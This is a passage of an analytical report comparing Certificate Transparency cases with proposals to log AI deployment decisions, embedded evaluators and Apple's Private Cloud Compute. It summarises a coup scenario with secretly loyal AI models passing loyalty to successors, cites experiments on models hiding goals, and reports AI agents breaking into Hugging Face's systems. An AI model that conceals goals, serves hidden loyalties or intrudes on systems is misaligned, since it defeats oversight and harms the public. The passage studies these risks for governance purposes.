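Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Sleevi (2015), an engineer at Google, writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that his team found several more questionable certificates using just the logs and a few minutes of work. Google sent them to other root store operators on 6 October. Six days later, after another audit, Symantec announced 164 more certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, bringing the total to 2,645 less than a month after its first report.

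Most of these certificates could not have harmed an existing website, because they were for unregistered domains, which have no visitors. Sleevi was more concerned that Symantec could not work out the size of the problem even after being alerted by Google and carrying out an audit. DigiNotar had the same difficulty, but in its case an intruder had deleted some of the records.

Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. It also demanded that Symantec explain why it had missed the certificates Google found and undergo an outside security audit. The auditors had to check whether employees could have used the testing tool to get certificates whose private keys they held, and whether Symantec protected its internal logs against tampering.

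The second investigation began on 19 January 2017, when Andrew Ayer, the founder of the monitoring service SSLMate, posted a list of suspicious Symantec certificates that he had found in the logs. According to *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. The logs contained the suspicious certificates but could not have revealed these failures, so Symantec had to explain how the certificates had come to be issued.

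Google and Symantec disagreed about how many certificates were affected. Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017), a reposted press article, quotes Google's statement that the number had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Google counted every certificate that the poorly supervised partners had issued over several years, while Symantec counted only the 127 that investigators had identified as misissued. eWEEK's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL/TLS Certificates* reports that Symantec called Google's claims "irresponsible" and exaggerated, and complained that Google had singled it out although several authorities were involved.

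In March 2017 Google proposed that Chrome gradually reduce the validity period it accepted for Symantec certificates, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. Chrome would also stop recognising the extended validation status of Symantec certificates for at least a year. After months of public debate, Google settled on a different plan, under which another company would issue Symantec's certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems. Symantec chose DigiCert to issue them, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of rebuilding.

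| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert's systems take over; Chrome will reject anything the old systems issue after this date |
| About 17 April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects certificates that the old systems issued before 1 June 2016 |
| About 23 October 2018 | Chrome 70 rejects all remaining certificates from the old systems, apart from a few issued by independently run intermediates |

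Chrome first stopped trusting the certificates issued before Google required Symantec to log everything, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the most at risk. The dates suggest that full logging kept the later certificates trusted for about six more months, although Google's timetable does not give logging as the reason.

Symantec's customers bore much of the burden. A shop that renewed its certificate through the old systems in autumn 2017 had to replace it again within a year. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that sites would stop working in Chrome and other major browsers if their owners did nothing.

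The case partly contradicts ENISA's suggestion that some authorities are "too large to fail". Browser makers removed a very large one, but it took 21 months from Ayer's post, whereas they removed DigiNotar within days. During those months browsers continued to accept most certificates from systems that Google no longer trusted.

### Twelve certificates for one address

The certificates that Cloudflare overlooked were for 1.1.1.1, where it runs a public service that looks up domain names. A phone or computer can't look up names until it reaches such a service, so it connects directly to the numerical address, and the certificate has to contain that address. An attacker with a false certificate and control of the connection could read a victim's lookups and send back false answers.

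The Croatian authority Fina issued twelve such certificates between February 2024 and August 2025. It revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven remained valid for between nine days and more than three months. Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its live systems and that someone had entered the wrong address. The certificates look like tests, with names such as test1.hr and a fictional company, TEST D.D.

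Cloudflare says it failed to monitor its own certificates in three ways. Its alert system did not handle certificates for IP addresses. Even if alerts had arrived, it had no adequate filter to pick out suspicious certificates from the huge number it orders, and staff could not check them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

On 1 September 2025 someone posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a discussion site. Cloudflare received a report through its vulnerability programme the next day and another early on 3 September, but staff misfiled both. Cloudflare reacted only when Zhang (2025) posted *Incident Report* to a Mozilla mailing list, listing three certificates that were still valid. It alerted Fina and Microsoft that afternoon. About nine hours later, Microsoft said it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last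 of them the next morning.

The first certificate had been issued more than 18 months earlier. Anyone who searched the logs for 1.1.1.1 in that time could have found it, and Cloudflare had better tools for this than almost any other site owner. A shortage of alerts was one obstacle, but two people's warnings also went astray after the certificates had become public.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because it depended on Fina logging the certificates when it did not have to. Browsers require SCTs, but most programs that look up domain names do not. An unlogged certificate from Fina would have worked equally well in such a program on Windows, whose root store included Fina, so an attacker could have left the certificate out of the logs. Fina seemed to regard publishing the certificates as part of the mistake, but Cloudflare pointed out that the mistake was signing them.

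Fina's absence from most root stores limited the possible damage. It may also have limited scrutiny, because the browser makers most active in investigating authorities had no decision to make about Fina. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2025), whose author once managed the Windows feature that updates trusted roots, notes that Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates. It adds that an attacker could use the logs to find and target small authorities with a record of mistakes.

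The post goes too far in claiming that a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 would give an attacker control of a victim's secure web sessions. False DNS answers could send the victim's browser to the wrong machine, but that machine would still need a certificate for the site the victim wanted. The post's suggestion about expiry dates is more useful. Fina's certificates were valid for a year, whereas Let's Encrypt's certificates for IP addresses last about six days. If the rules had required such short lifetimes, each false certificate would have expired within days, whether or not anyone found it.

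### What became of Fina

Mozilla had never trusted Fina's certificates, so it had no penalty to threaten, but it still asked the company to publish an incident report. Fina published one the next day, and its employee Perincic then answered outsiders' questions for months in the public thread *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*.

The thread shows that the problem went beyond a typing error. Since 2019, Fina's rules had allowed staff to issue test certificates from the live system, and its routine checks sampled customers' certificates but not test ones. Fina counted 13 certificates because it had also issued one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to the software company Oracle. Outsiders searched the logs and certificate databases and found more that broke the rules, including certificates for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. Fina said it had first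 concentrated on the two cases it considered most dangerous.

Many authorities use software called a linter, which checks each certificate for errors before issue. Fina did not use one until December 2025. Perincic said its certificate software could not supply the unsigned drafts that the rules seemed to require for this check. He attributed other failures to staff turnover and poor training. Full audits every year under EU rules had not led Fina to remove the paragraph about test certificates.

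The Croatian supervisor demanded a new audit by a firm that had never audited Fina. Procurement rules delayed the contract until December, and the Czech firm TayllorCox delivered its report in February 2026. By then Fina had banned the old kind of test certificate, rewritten its rules and retrained staff. Fina said it had completed every planned measure, but by March 2026 it had not filed the report that would formally close the case.

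Microsoft, whose root store was the only major one to have accepted Fina, does not seem to have removed it. In February 2026 Fina was still sending its audit documents to Microsoft's root programme, and the thread contains no mention of a penalty beyond the blocking of individual certificates. The public reports did lead to quick revocation and slower reforms.

In *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026), Microsoft proposed requiring certificate authorities to disclose all incidents publicly from April 2026. A list of Microsoft-approved logs was to be added later. These changes would address some of the weaknesses in the Fina case, but a list of logs helps only if the software on users' machines rejects certificates that are not in those logs.

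### Who can remove an authority

Browser makers, not a court or regulator, forced Symantec out of the market, and their decisions apply in every country at once. They can also choose milder penalties, such as blocking one certificate, requiring an authority to log every certificate it issues, or rejecting only certificates issued after a certain date.

The logs make the last of these penalties more precise. In July 2026 the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional (2026) accepted that Chrome would phase it out, after Chrome's root programme told it that some of its intermediates did not meet the rules. Chrome set the cutoff at the end of 30 September 2026, measured by the time in the SCTs. An authority could backdate a certificate to get round a cutoff, but it would need a log's help to backdate the SCTs. When Microsoft (2025) stopped trusting new certificates from listed roots of the authority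 Entrust, it instead used the start date in the certificate, which the authority writes itself.

Because of this power, a log entry can give an authority a reason to change its behaviour. Symantec could not ignore Chrome, though it could have ignored an angry site owner as long as the owner's visitors saw no warning. The process was also more open than an ordinary commercial decision. Google published its proposal, Symantec and others argued against it on public mailing lists, and the final plan differed substantially from the original.

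However, the process depended heavily on one company. Google found the first certificate, investigated the authority and wrote the penalty. In January 2017, the month of Ayer's post, it announced its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services. Google was therefore judging a company in a market it was entering, though there is no evidence that commercial interest drove the decision, and Symantec's customers went largely to DigiCert through the sale.

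Mozilla was formally independent, but it had less freedom than that implies. In May 2017 Gervase Markham described a three-way negotiation with Symantec and Google, based on Google's proposal. By July, he was saying that Mozilla could choose an earlier date than Google's, but would then have to take the lead on the risk of breaking websites. Mozilla would accept Google's date unless it decided otherwise by the end of the month. A smaller browser that rejects a popular authority on its own mainly loses users, who see warnings on sites that work in other browsers.

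The alternative to strict browser makers may be lax ones. *Unmitigated Risk* argues that Microsoft trusts far too many small authorities and takes little part in overseeing them, leaving Windows users exposed to authorities that other companies refuse. Fina is an example. In both the Fina and Symantec cases, outsiders did much of the investigating and could then only ask a root store operator to act on what they found.

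Certificate issuance has also become concentrated. According to the same post, Let's Encrypt's parent organisation accounted for 46.5% of unexpired precertificates in September 2025, and DigiCert for 22.2%. Google had 8.9% and Microsoft 3.5%, so two of the companies that decide which authorities to trust also compete with them.

### Kazakhstan's root certificate

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate on their devices. The government said this would protect people from fraud and hacking, but the root also allowed the government to intercept encrypted traffic without compromising an existing authority. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that someone was using the root to intercept connections to sites including Facebook and Google.

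Certificate Transparency offered no protection here. Chrome does not require SCTs for certificates that lead to a root the user has added, because companies use such roots to inspect traffic on their own networks. Pinning has the same exception. The researchers found the interception by testing connections into the country. Monitoring the logs would not have revealed it.

In August 2019 Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the Kazakh root even if a user had installed it. The government had already announced the end of what it called a trial. It tried again in December 2020, and the three companies and Microsoft blocked the new root as well.

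The browser makers overrode both a government's instruction and a setting that users had changed. Their defence is that users have not freely chosen to be watched if refusing would cut them off from websites. That is persuasive for Kazakhstan, but it leaves private companies to decide which locally installed roots are coercive. For example, browsers accept roots that employers use to inspect staff traffic, although employees may have little more choice.

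### The European Union's Article 45

In 2021 the European Commission proposed revising eIDAS, the EU's regulation on digital identity and signatures. Article 45 of the proposal would require browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates, which state the legal identity of the organisation behind a website. National governments supervise the authorities that issue these certificates.

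Supporters wanted people to be able to see who runs a website. Browser makers had gradually stopped displaying company names prominently, even for certificates with strict identity checks. Supporters also objected to a few mostly American companies deciding which European authorities could do business, when those authorities already answered to public supervisors and could appeal to courts.

Opponents, including Mozilla and several hundred security researchers who signed an open letter in November 2023, feared that browsers would have to accept any authority that a single member state had approved, and that a government could then use such an authority to intercept traffic across the Union. The draft also barred browsers from imposing requirements beyond those in the regulation, which critics thought could stop browsers from requiring logging.

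The final regulation, which came into force in May 2024, kept the duty to recognise the certificates and the bar on additional mandatory requirements. But its introductory recitals say that recognition should not affect browsers' freedom to secure web traffic and check domains with the technology they consider best. A new Article 45a lets browsers take precautionary measures against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. They must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the authority's approval, it can ask the browsers to lift the measures.

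The compromise can be read in two ways. If browsers treat a qualified certificate only as evidence of identity, and still require an ordinary certificate for encryption, they can keep their root stores and logging rules. If they have to accept the qualified certificate for encryption as well, much of the opponents' objection still applies. *Unmitigated Risk* reported in September 2025 that browser makers were negotiating to keep the two kinds of trust separate, but it still described the regulation as forcing browsers to trust weak authorities.

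Fina is on the EU's list of authorities approved to issue qualified website certificates, so its case illustrates each side's concerns. Its annual audits under the EU system had missed a rule that let staff issue certificates without checking who controlled an address. In November 2025 Perincic said that Fina logged all its website certificates except 33 valid ones that payment companies use to identify themselves under EU law. Those 33 were qualified certificates. However, the Croatian supervisor made Fina accept a full audit by a new firm, and Microsoft is not known to have required one. Microsoft could block the false certificates within hours. The supervisor needed five months to get its audit, but the audit examined the procedures that had produced those certificates.

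## Which decisions about an AI deployment could be logged

The public could hold Symantec and Fina to account because anyone could look up the certificates they had logged. AI companies choose which model a service runs, what it may do, and who may use it without the usual restrictions, but outsiders often learn of these choices only if the company announces them. Some researchers fear that a few insiders or officials could exploit this secrecy to gain power over a country.

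### How a few people could gain power unseen

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

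AI systems that could do these people's jobs would weaken this check. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with systems that obey only one person. Leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into other people's computers. They could also build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to them. In one of the scenarios, a chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually one of its successors runs military equipment, without anyone else needing to know about the loyalty.

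In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argued that it would be enough for a plotter if 10% of AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

The argument is explicitly about AI systems far beyond those of 2025, which would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as hacking and strategic planning. The evidence is mostly reasoning and invented scenarios, along with experiments showing that a model can hide its goals until it has a chance to act on them. But someone who finds coups far-fetched might still want to know who received a model without its safeguards, since the same access would help an ordinary criminal.

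*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI developers disclose what their systems can do, including those used only in-house, and who is using them, for what, and with how much computing power. It also recommends that developers share the rules they train their models to follow, their safeguards against coups, and their own estimates of the risk. The paper argues that publishing everything would be best for preventing coups, but accepts that some details would help attackers or expose trade secrets. It recommends that companies share those details with many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to check that the information was accurate and the redactions were justified.

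Two of their security proposals resemble parts of the certificate system. The first is for companies to log their own use of AI and review the logs for attempts to tamper with models. The second is for companies to compute a hash of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as soon as training ends, and store the hash in several safe places. Anyone with a copy of the hash could later check whether someone had altered the model.

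Davidson and his co-authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argue that a measure becomes harder to remove once it is well established and people understand the reasons for it. They add that some leaders may consider seizing power only if they see an easy opportunity.

### Five conditions from the certificate record

The history of certificates suggests five conditions that a public log must meet to restrain the people whose decisions it records.

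A decision can be logged only if it is a discrete act, such as a certificate authority signing a certificate. Symantec's poor supervision of its partners was not a discrete act, so no log could record it.

Someone has to refuse acts that are missing from the log. Most authorities put off adding SCTs to their extended validation certificates until Chrome was about to penalise those without them. Fina could have skipped logging, and many Windows programs would still have accepted its certificates because they didn't check.

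Someone who can recognise a wrong entry also has to be checking the log. Google and Cloudflare both knew which certificates they had ordered, but only Google noticed a false one quickly.

The log has to be outside the control of the organisation it covers. The intruder at DigiNotar could delete the company's records but could not have deleted copies held elsewhere.

Finally, a sanction has to follow. Symantec lost its certificate business, while Fina lost only the false certificates and was slow to reform. The companies differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence for the effect of sanctions.

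### Four decisions put to the test

A company that offers an AI model as a service makes many decisions that affect what the model does. The table shows whether four of them could be logged. Standing instructions are text that the company gives the model before every conversation, usually without showing it to users. Safeguards are the training, filters and account settings that make a service refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with hacking.

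| Condition | Releasing a model version | Changing its standing instructions | Granting a customer looser safeguards | Approving an exception for a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, recordable act | Yes, with a date and a fingerprint of the weights | Yes, though the text may change often and differ between users | Yes, if it is a setting on an account | Only if someone writes it down |
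| Refusal of unlogged acts | Possible for cloud platforms and business customers | Hard, because users can't see which text the server used | Unlikely, because the customer wants the looser version | Unlikely, because the government wants the exception |
| Recognising a wrong entry | Partly, by people who tested that version | Yes, if the company publishes the text | Partly, if the entry gives a reason | Only by people allowed to know about it |
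| Log outside the company's control | Easy, because a fingerprint reveals almost nothing | Easy | Possible if the entry hides the customer's name | Doubtful, because a state can order secrecy |
| Sanction | Customers can leave and regulators can act | Mostly bad publicity | Regulators, if the law gives them the power | Courts, legislators or voters |

Releasing a model is the deployment decision most like issuing a certificate. It happens on a particular date, and some companies already have a formal approval that could be logged. For example, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the company goes ahead partly because a model adds little to existing risks.

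A log entry would have to cover a model's safeguards as well as a fingerprint of its weights, because a company can offer the same model with different restrictions. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. If a company changes only the filters around a model, the fingerprint stays the same, and a log of weights alone would show one release instead of two.

It is also hard to recognise a bad release. A website owner can spot a bad certificate by remembering whether it ordered one, but no one has a comparable list of what a model should do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from test results beyond the settings of the test. Evaluators could use a log to confirm that a company had released the version they tested, but not that the version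 was safe.

Standing instructions are easier to judge because anyone can read them. But the company runs the server, so users can't easily tell whether the server is using the published text. Checking this would require attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which software a machine is running. Apple combines attestation with a public log for one of its AI services.

The decision to give a customer looser safeguards is the one most relevant to the fear about exclusive access. OpenAI limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so someone has to decide who gets the full version. A log entry for such a decision could contain the date, the model, the restriction lifted, the type of customer, the reason, the approver's role and the date the permission ends. It could replace the customer's name with a commitment, a published value that hides the name but lets an auditor check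 later that it hasn't been changed.

Suppose a log showed 40 grants of cyber features to security firms and one to a political consultancy. A journalist could ask about the odd one without knowing the consultancy's name. The 41 entries would also contradict a company's claim to have approved only a dozen customers. But the company would choose the label for each customer, and a dishonest one would call the consultancy a security firm. The log would therefore need auditors who could see the hidden names.

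Exceptions for governments are the least suited to logging. Some may be contract clauses, but others may be conversations in which a manager agrees not to enforce a rule, which leaves nothing to log. According to Forethought, contracts for government use often require the company to keep no data, and a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Such an order makes the privilege public, but exceptions agreed in private could stay secret for years.

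### Where the analogy strains

Different parties order, issue and check certificates, but the same staff may fill all three roles when an AI company uses its own system internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and some to stay there for their whole working life. A system that stayed internal would have no customers who could refuse it for being unlogged. Company policy may not provide a check either. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployments.

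The best answer is to have the machines that hold the model block uses that break the rules. Forethought suggests that companies allow access to models without guardrails only through interfaces that record their use or with several people's permission. A company could also set up its servers to run a model only after receiving a receipt from an outside log, much as browsers require SCTs. Senior insiders might switch off that check, much as DigiNotar's staff apparently left many signing keys active all the time. The check would be more reliable if another organisation controlled it, such as the cloud provider that owned the servers.

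A false certificate is useless until a victim's software accepts it, so browsers can protect people by refusing it. But a thief or disloyal employee with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own machines without anyone else's approval.

Companies can reply that they should prevent copying in the first place, and that the largest models need so much computing power that few people could run them in secret. Data centre operators could ask customers running very large systems to show a log entry, but this would not stop a government with its own data centres, and it would work less well as computing became cheaper. The log would still help if someone found a copy, because the company could not claim that it had approved a use all along if the log had no entry for it. A whistleblower would then need to prove only that the model was running, not what its users intended.

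Harm may also come before anyone reads the log. This can happen with certificates too, but a waiting period for them proved impractical. Decisions about powerful AI models are much rarer than certificates, so a delay would disrupt fewer people. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), one option is to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

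A public log would make a waiting period more useful, because outsiders would know when it had started. The proposed wait covers only the development of successors, but a company could also wait before granting looser safeguards. That wait would need an exception for emergencies, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and people could abuse the exception. For slower plots, a log might give enough warning without any wait. In the scenario of the secretly loyal AI systems, the conspirators would have to train several generations and get one of them into the military, so others would have more time to notice than the minutes an attacker needs to use a false certificate. But the log would help only if it recorded who ordered each training run and which data and code they used, which the four decisions in the table do not cover.

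Finally, a state can exempt itself. Google, Mozilla and Apple could block Kazakhstan's root because the Kazakh government had little power over them. An American AI company has much less freedom to refuse the American government, which can classify the work, buy the system outright or change the law.

Forethought would prefer oversight by other parts of the same state. It proposes a legal requirement to log the government's use of AI comprehensively and to treat the logs as federal records. Software would report suspicious activity to bodies such as congressional committees or a court like the one that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and whistleblowers would be free to speak to Congress. Congress could realistically make this law by adding it to one of the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. Classified entries would stay secret from the public, but the president's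 staff could not delete them unnoticed if another branch held a copy.

The proposal works only while the other branches are independent. Davidson describes how a head of state can carry out a coup gradually by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists. If everyone who reads the log owes their job to the president, the log would record the abuse without restraining it. In an autocracy, the proposal would not work at all.

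### Outsiders inside the company

AI companies began to offer a different kind of visibility in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access similar to employees'. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that his offer included desks, access badges, company computers, direct access to staff and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

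OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

The terms of embedded evaluation took longer to settle. Anthropic announced its first partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and acknowledged there that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not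 seeking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

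Embedded evaluators can see things that no public log would contain. They can ask an employee why a manager approved an exception, read internal discussions and watch a model during training. Most importantly, they can find decisions that nobody recorded. METR and Redwood Research showed the value of this access when they investigated how AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. They planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Readers of a public log could not have questioned staff about those gaps.

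The same investigation shows how dependence on a company can affect inspectors. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they had eventually received, but said that some of their drafting and redaction choices reflected a concern that companies might not invite evaluators in after future incidents. Company staff face pressures too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them said publicly that they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

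The bank comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because regulators appoint a bank's supervisors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. More than 100 researchers signed a letter on 18 September arguing that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the AI companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work. METR takes no money from AI companies, though critics have questioned its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

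Anyone can read a log without an invitation, including a rival, a foreign regulator or a historian, and the company can't quietly change an entry after a dispute. A log can also cover every decision of a given type, whereas a small team can only sample. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He may have an interest in more auditing, but simple arithmetic supports him. If evaluators examined one decision in 20, chosen at random, they would have a 5% chance of finding the only improper exception. If there were 20 improper exceptions, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one.

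If Anthropic counts a customer's identity as customer data, METR may be unable to check which customers received looser safeguards. A log entry that hid the customer's name would at least show that someone had received them.

Embedded evaluators could run a version of DigiNotar's daily check, comparing the settings on a company's live systems with the entries in a public log. They could look for any model, instruction or permission that was in use but missing from the log, which outside readers can't find.

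The arrangement with the evaluators is voluntary. If a company ended it, the evaluators would lose their access, but everyone would still have the log up to that day and could see if the entries stopped.

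## AI services whose software is publicly logged

Embedded evaluators can compare a company's live systems with its records only while the company gives them access. An iPhone makes a narrower version of that check before it sends a request to Apple's AI servers, and it sends the request only to servers running software listed in a public log. Meta and Google have built similar services, though Google launched its version in 2025 without the check by the phone.

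### One request, from the phone to the server

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, runs small models on the user's device and sends harder requests to larger models in data centres. The large models can't work on encrypted text, so the servers have to decrypt each request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the data-centre service in June 2024, points out that outsiders generally can't check a cloud company's promise not to keep such data. A new software version could start recording requests by accident, and researchers would have no way to detect it.

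A server's software image is the complete package of operating system and programs that it runs. Apple records the image's measurements, which are hashes of its code, in an append-only log, and publishes the image so that researchers can examine it.

The servers use the same security hardware as an iPhone. This hardware loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add code while the server is running. It also holds a private key that nobody can copy out. The server uses this key to produce an attestation of the software it is running.

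The phone also needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine Apple server and not to a program imitating one. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components during manufacture, seals the machine and inspects it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's key. According to Apple's description in an audit report by EY (2026), the certificate authority for these servers is kept offline, and Apple's software compares each server's measurements with the log before the authority signs.

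When the user makes a request, a load balancer, which spreads work across servers, offers the phone a small group of servers. The phone checks their certificates and attestations, compares the measurements with the log, and encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it. One of them runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

Apple also tries to stop an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. Another company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a single-use token showing that it comes from a legitimate device without revealing whose device it is.

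### How the design compares with the web's

Most parts of the service have a counterpart in the certificate system:

| On the web | In Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|
| An authority signs a certificate | Apple signs a software image |
| Logs run by several organisations list certificates | A log published by Apple lists the measurements of software images |
| A website presents its certificate and SCTs | A server presents its certificate and attestation |
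| The browser rejects a certificate without SCTs | The phone withholds its request from a server whose software is not in the log |
| Monitors look for certificates that nobody ordered | Researchers look for code that breaks Apple's promises |
| Browser makers can remove an authority | Users can stop using the service |

Apple's rule is stricter than the browsers' in that its phones require server software to be in the log already, whereas a browser accepts a log's promise to add a certificate. This is practical because Apple releases server software far less often than authorities issue certificates, so it can wait for each release to be logged.

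Apple's system divides roles much less than Certificate Transparency does. Browsers require receipts from two separate log operators, whereas Apple writes the server software, publishes the log and writes the phone software that checks it. In the original design, Apple also makes the chips and certifies the servers. Its 2024 description doesn't mention any outside organisation that runs or countersigns the log. Researchers can check that their own copy of the log has only been added to, but without witnesses they can't rule out that some phones receive a different copy, known as a split view.

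Apple could deceive a phone without a second log. Its certificate authority could certify a key held by an ordinary computer, and Apple could then pass that computer off as running any software in the log. The log would look normal. Apple's internal checks and the outside observer make this hard for a few disloyal employees, but they would offer less protection if the company's leaders ordered it.

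### What researchers can examine

Apple publishes the operating system, applications and other executable code for every production version of Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download a release, start it in a simulated server, modify it and send test requests to demonstration models. The tools also check that the log is consistent. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that gives the attacker full control of the code on a server, and $100,000 for a way to run software that the attestation doesn't cover.

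Apple has released source code for only some security components. For the rest, researchers have to work from the compiled programs, which takes more skill and time. In its 2024 announcements, Apple also didn't promise to publish the weights of the models that answer real requests.

Phones can also accept software that outsiders know only by its hashes, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish an image, or less if the relevant software updates come out sooner. A certificate log with a 24-hour merge delay exposes a certificate much faster, and the entry contains the name that the site owner needs to check. To find out whether an entry in Apple's log is harmful, a researcher has to study a large body of code.

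A server's code may not determine everything it does. The table of contents of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, lists a chapter on settings and files that change a running server's behavior. Researchers therefore need to know which settings were in force as well as which software image the server started.

Apple also hires auditors and publishes a report every three months. The reports cover only how Apple prepares and protects the servers, and the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves. A reader might find signs of carelessness in certifying servers, but couldn't learn from the reports whether the model or its instructions had changed.

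### The move into Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the service would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple had built its newest models using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. It wanted the Google-hosted servers for the most demanding tasks, while its own servers continue to handle other requests.

The new machines use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. The Intel and NVIDIA chips isolate Apple's software from the rest of the machine, so Google's administrators shouldn't be able to read the data. Apple does not rely on this isolation alone, and says it treats all the software, including the layer beneath its own, as subject to public inspection. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google developed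 an open-source version of that layer.

Apple made two further changes because it no longer builds the hardware. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, which should make it harder for someone to slip in a tampered one. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestations rooted in hardware from at least two independent companies, so that a dishonest employee at one chip maker could not forge the evidence alone. Apple's phones still accept only software that Apple has approved.

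The announcement also said that the new servers would gain their full protections gradually during a summer preview, so some early users may have relied on an unfinished system.

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that Apple repeated its old promise although its own security chip was no longer part of the new machines. It also argues that nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source code is what the servers run, because outsiders can't rebuild an identical image from it. The second objection is narrower than it sounds. Apple publishes the finished images, so researchers can compare their hashes with the log and study the programs directly. They can't show that a particular piece of source code produced those programs, which makes hidden behaviour harder to find.

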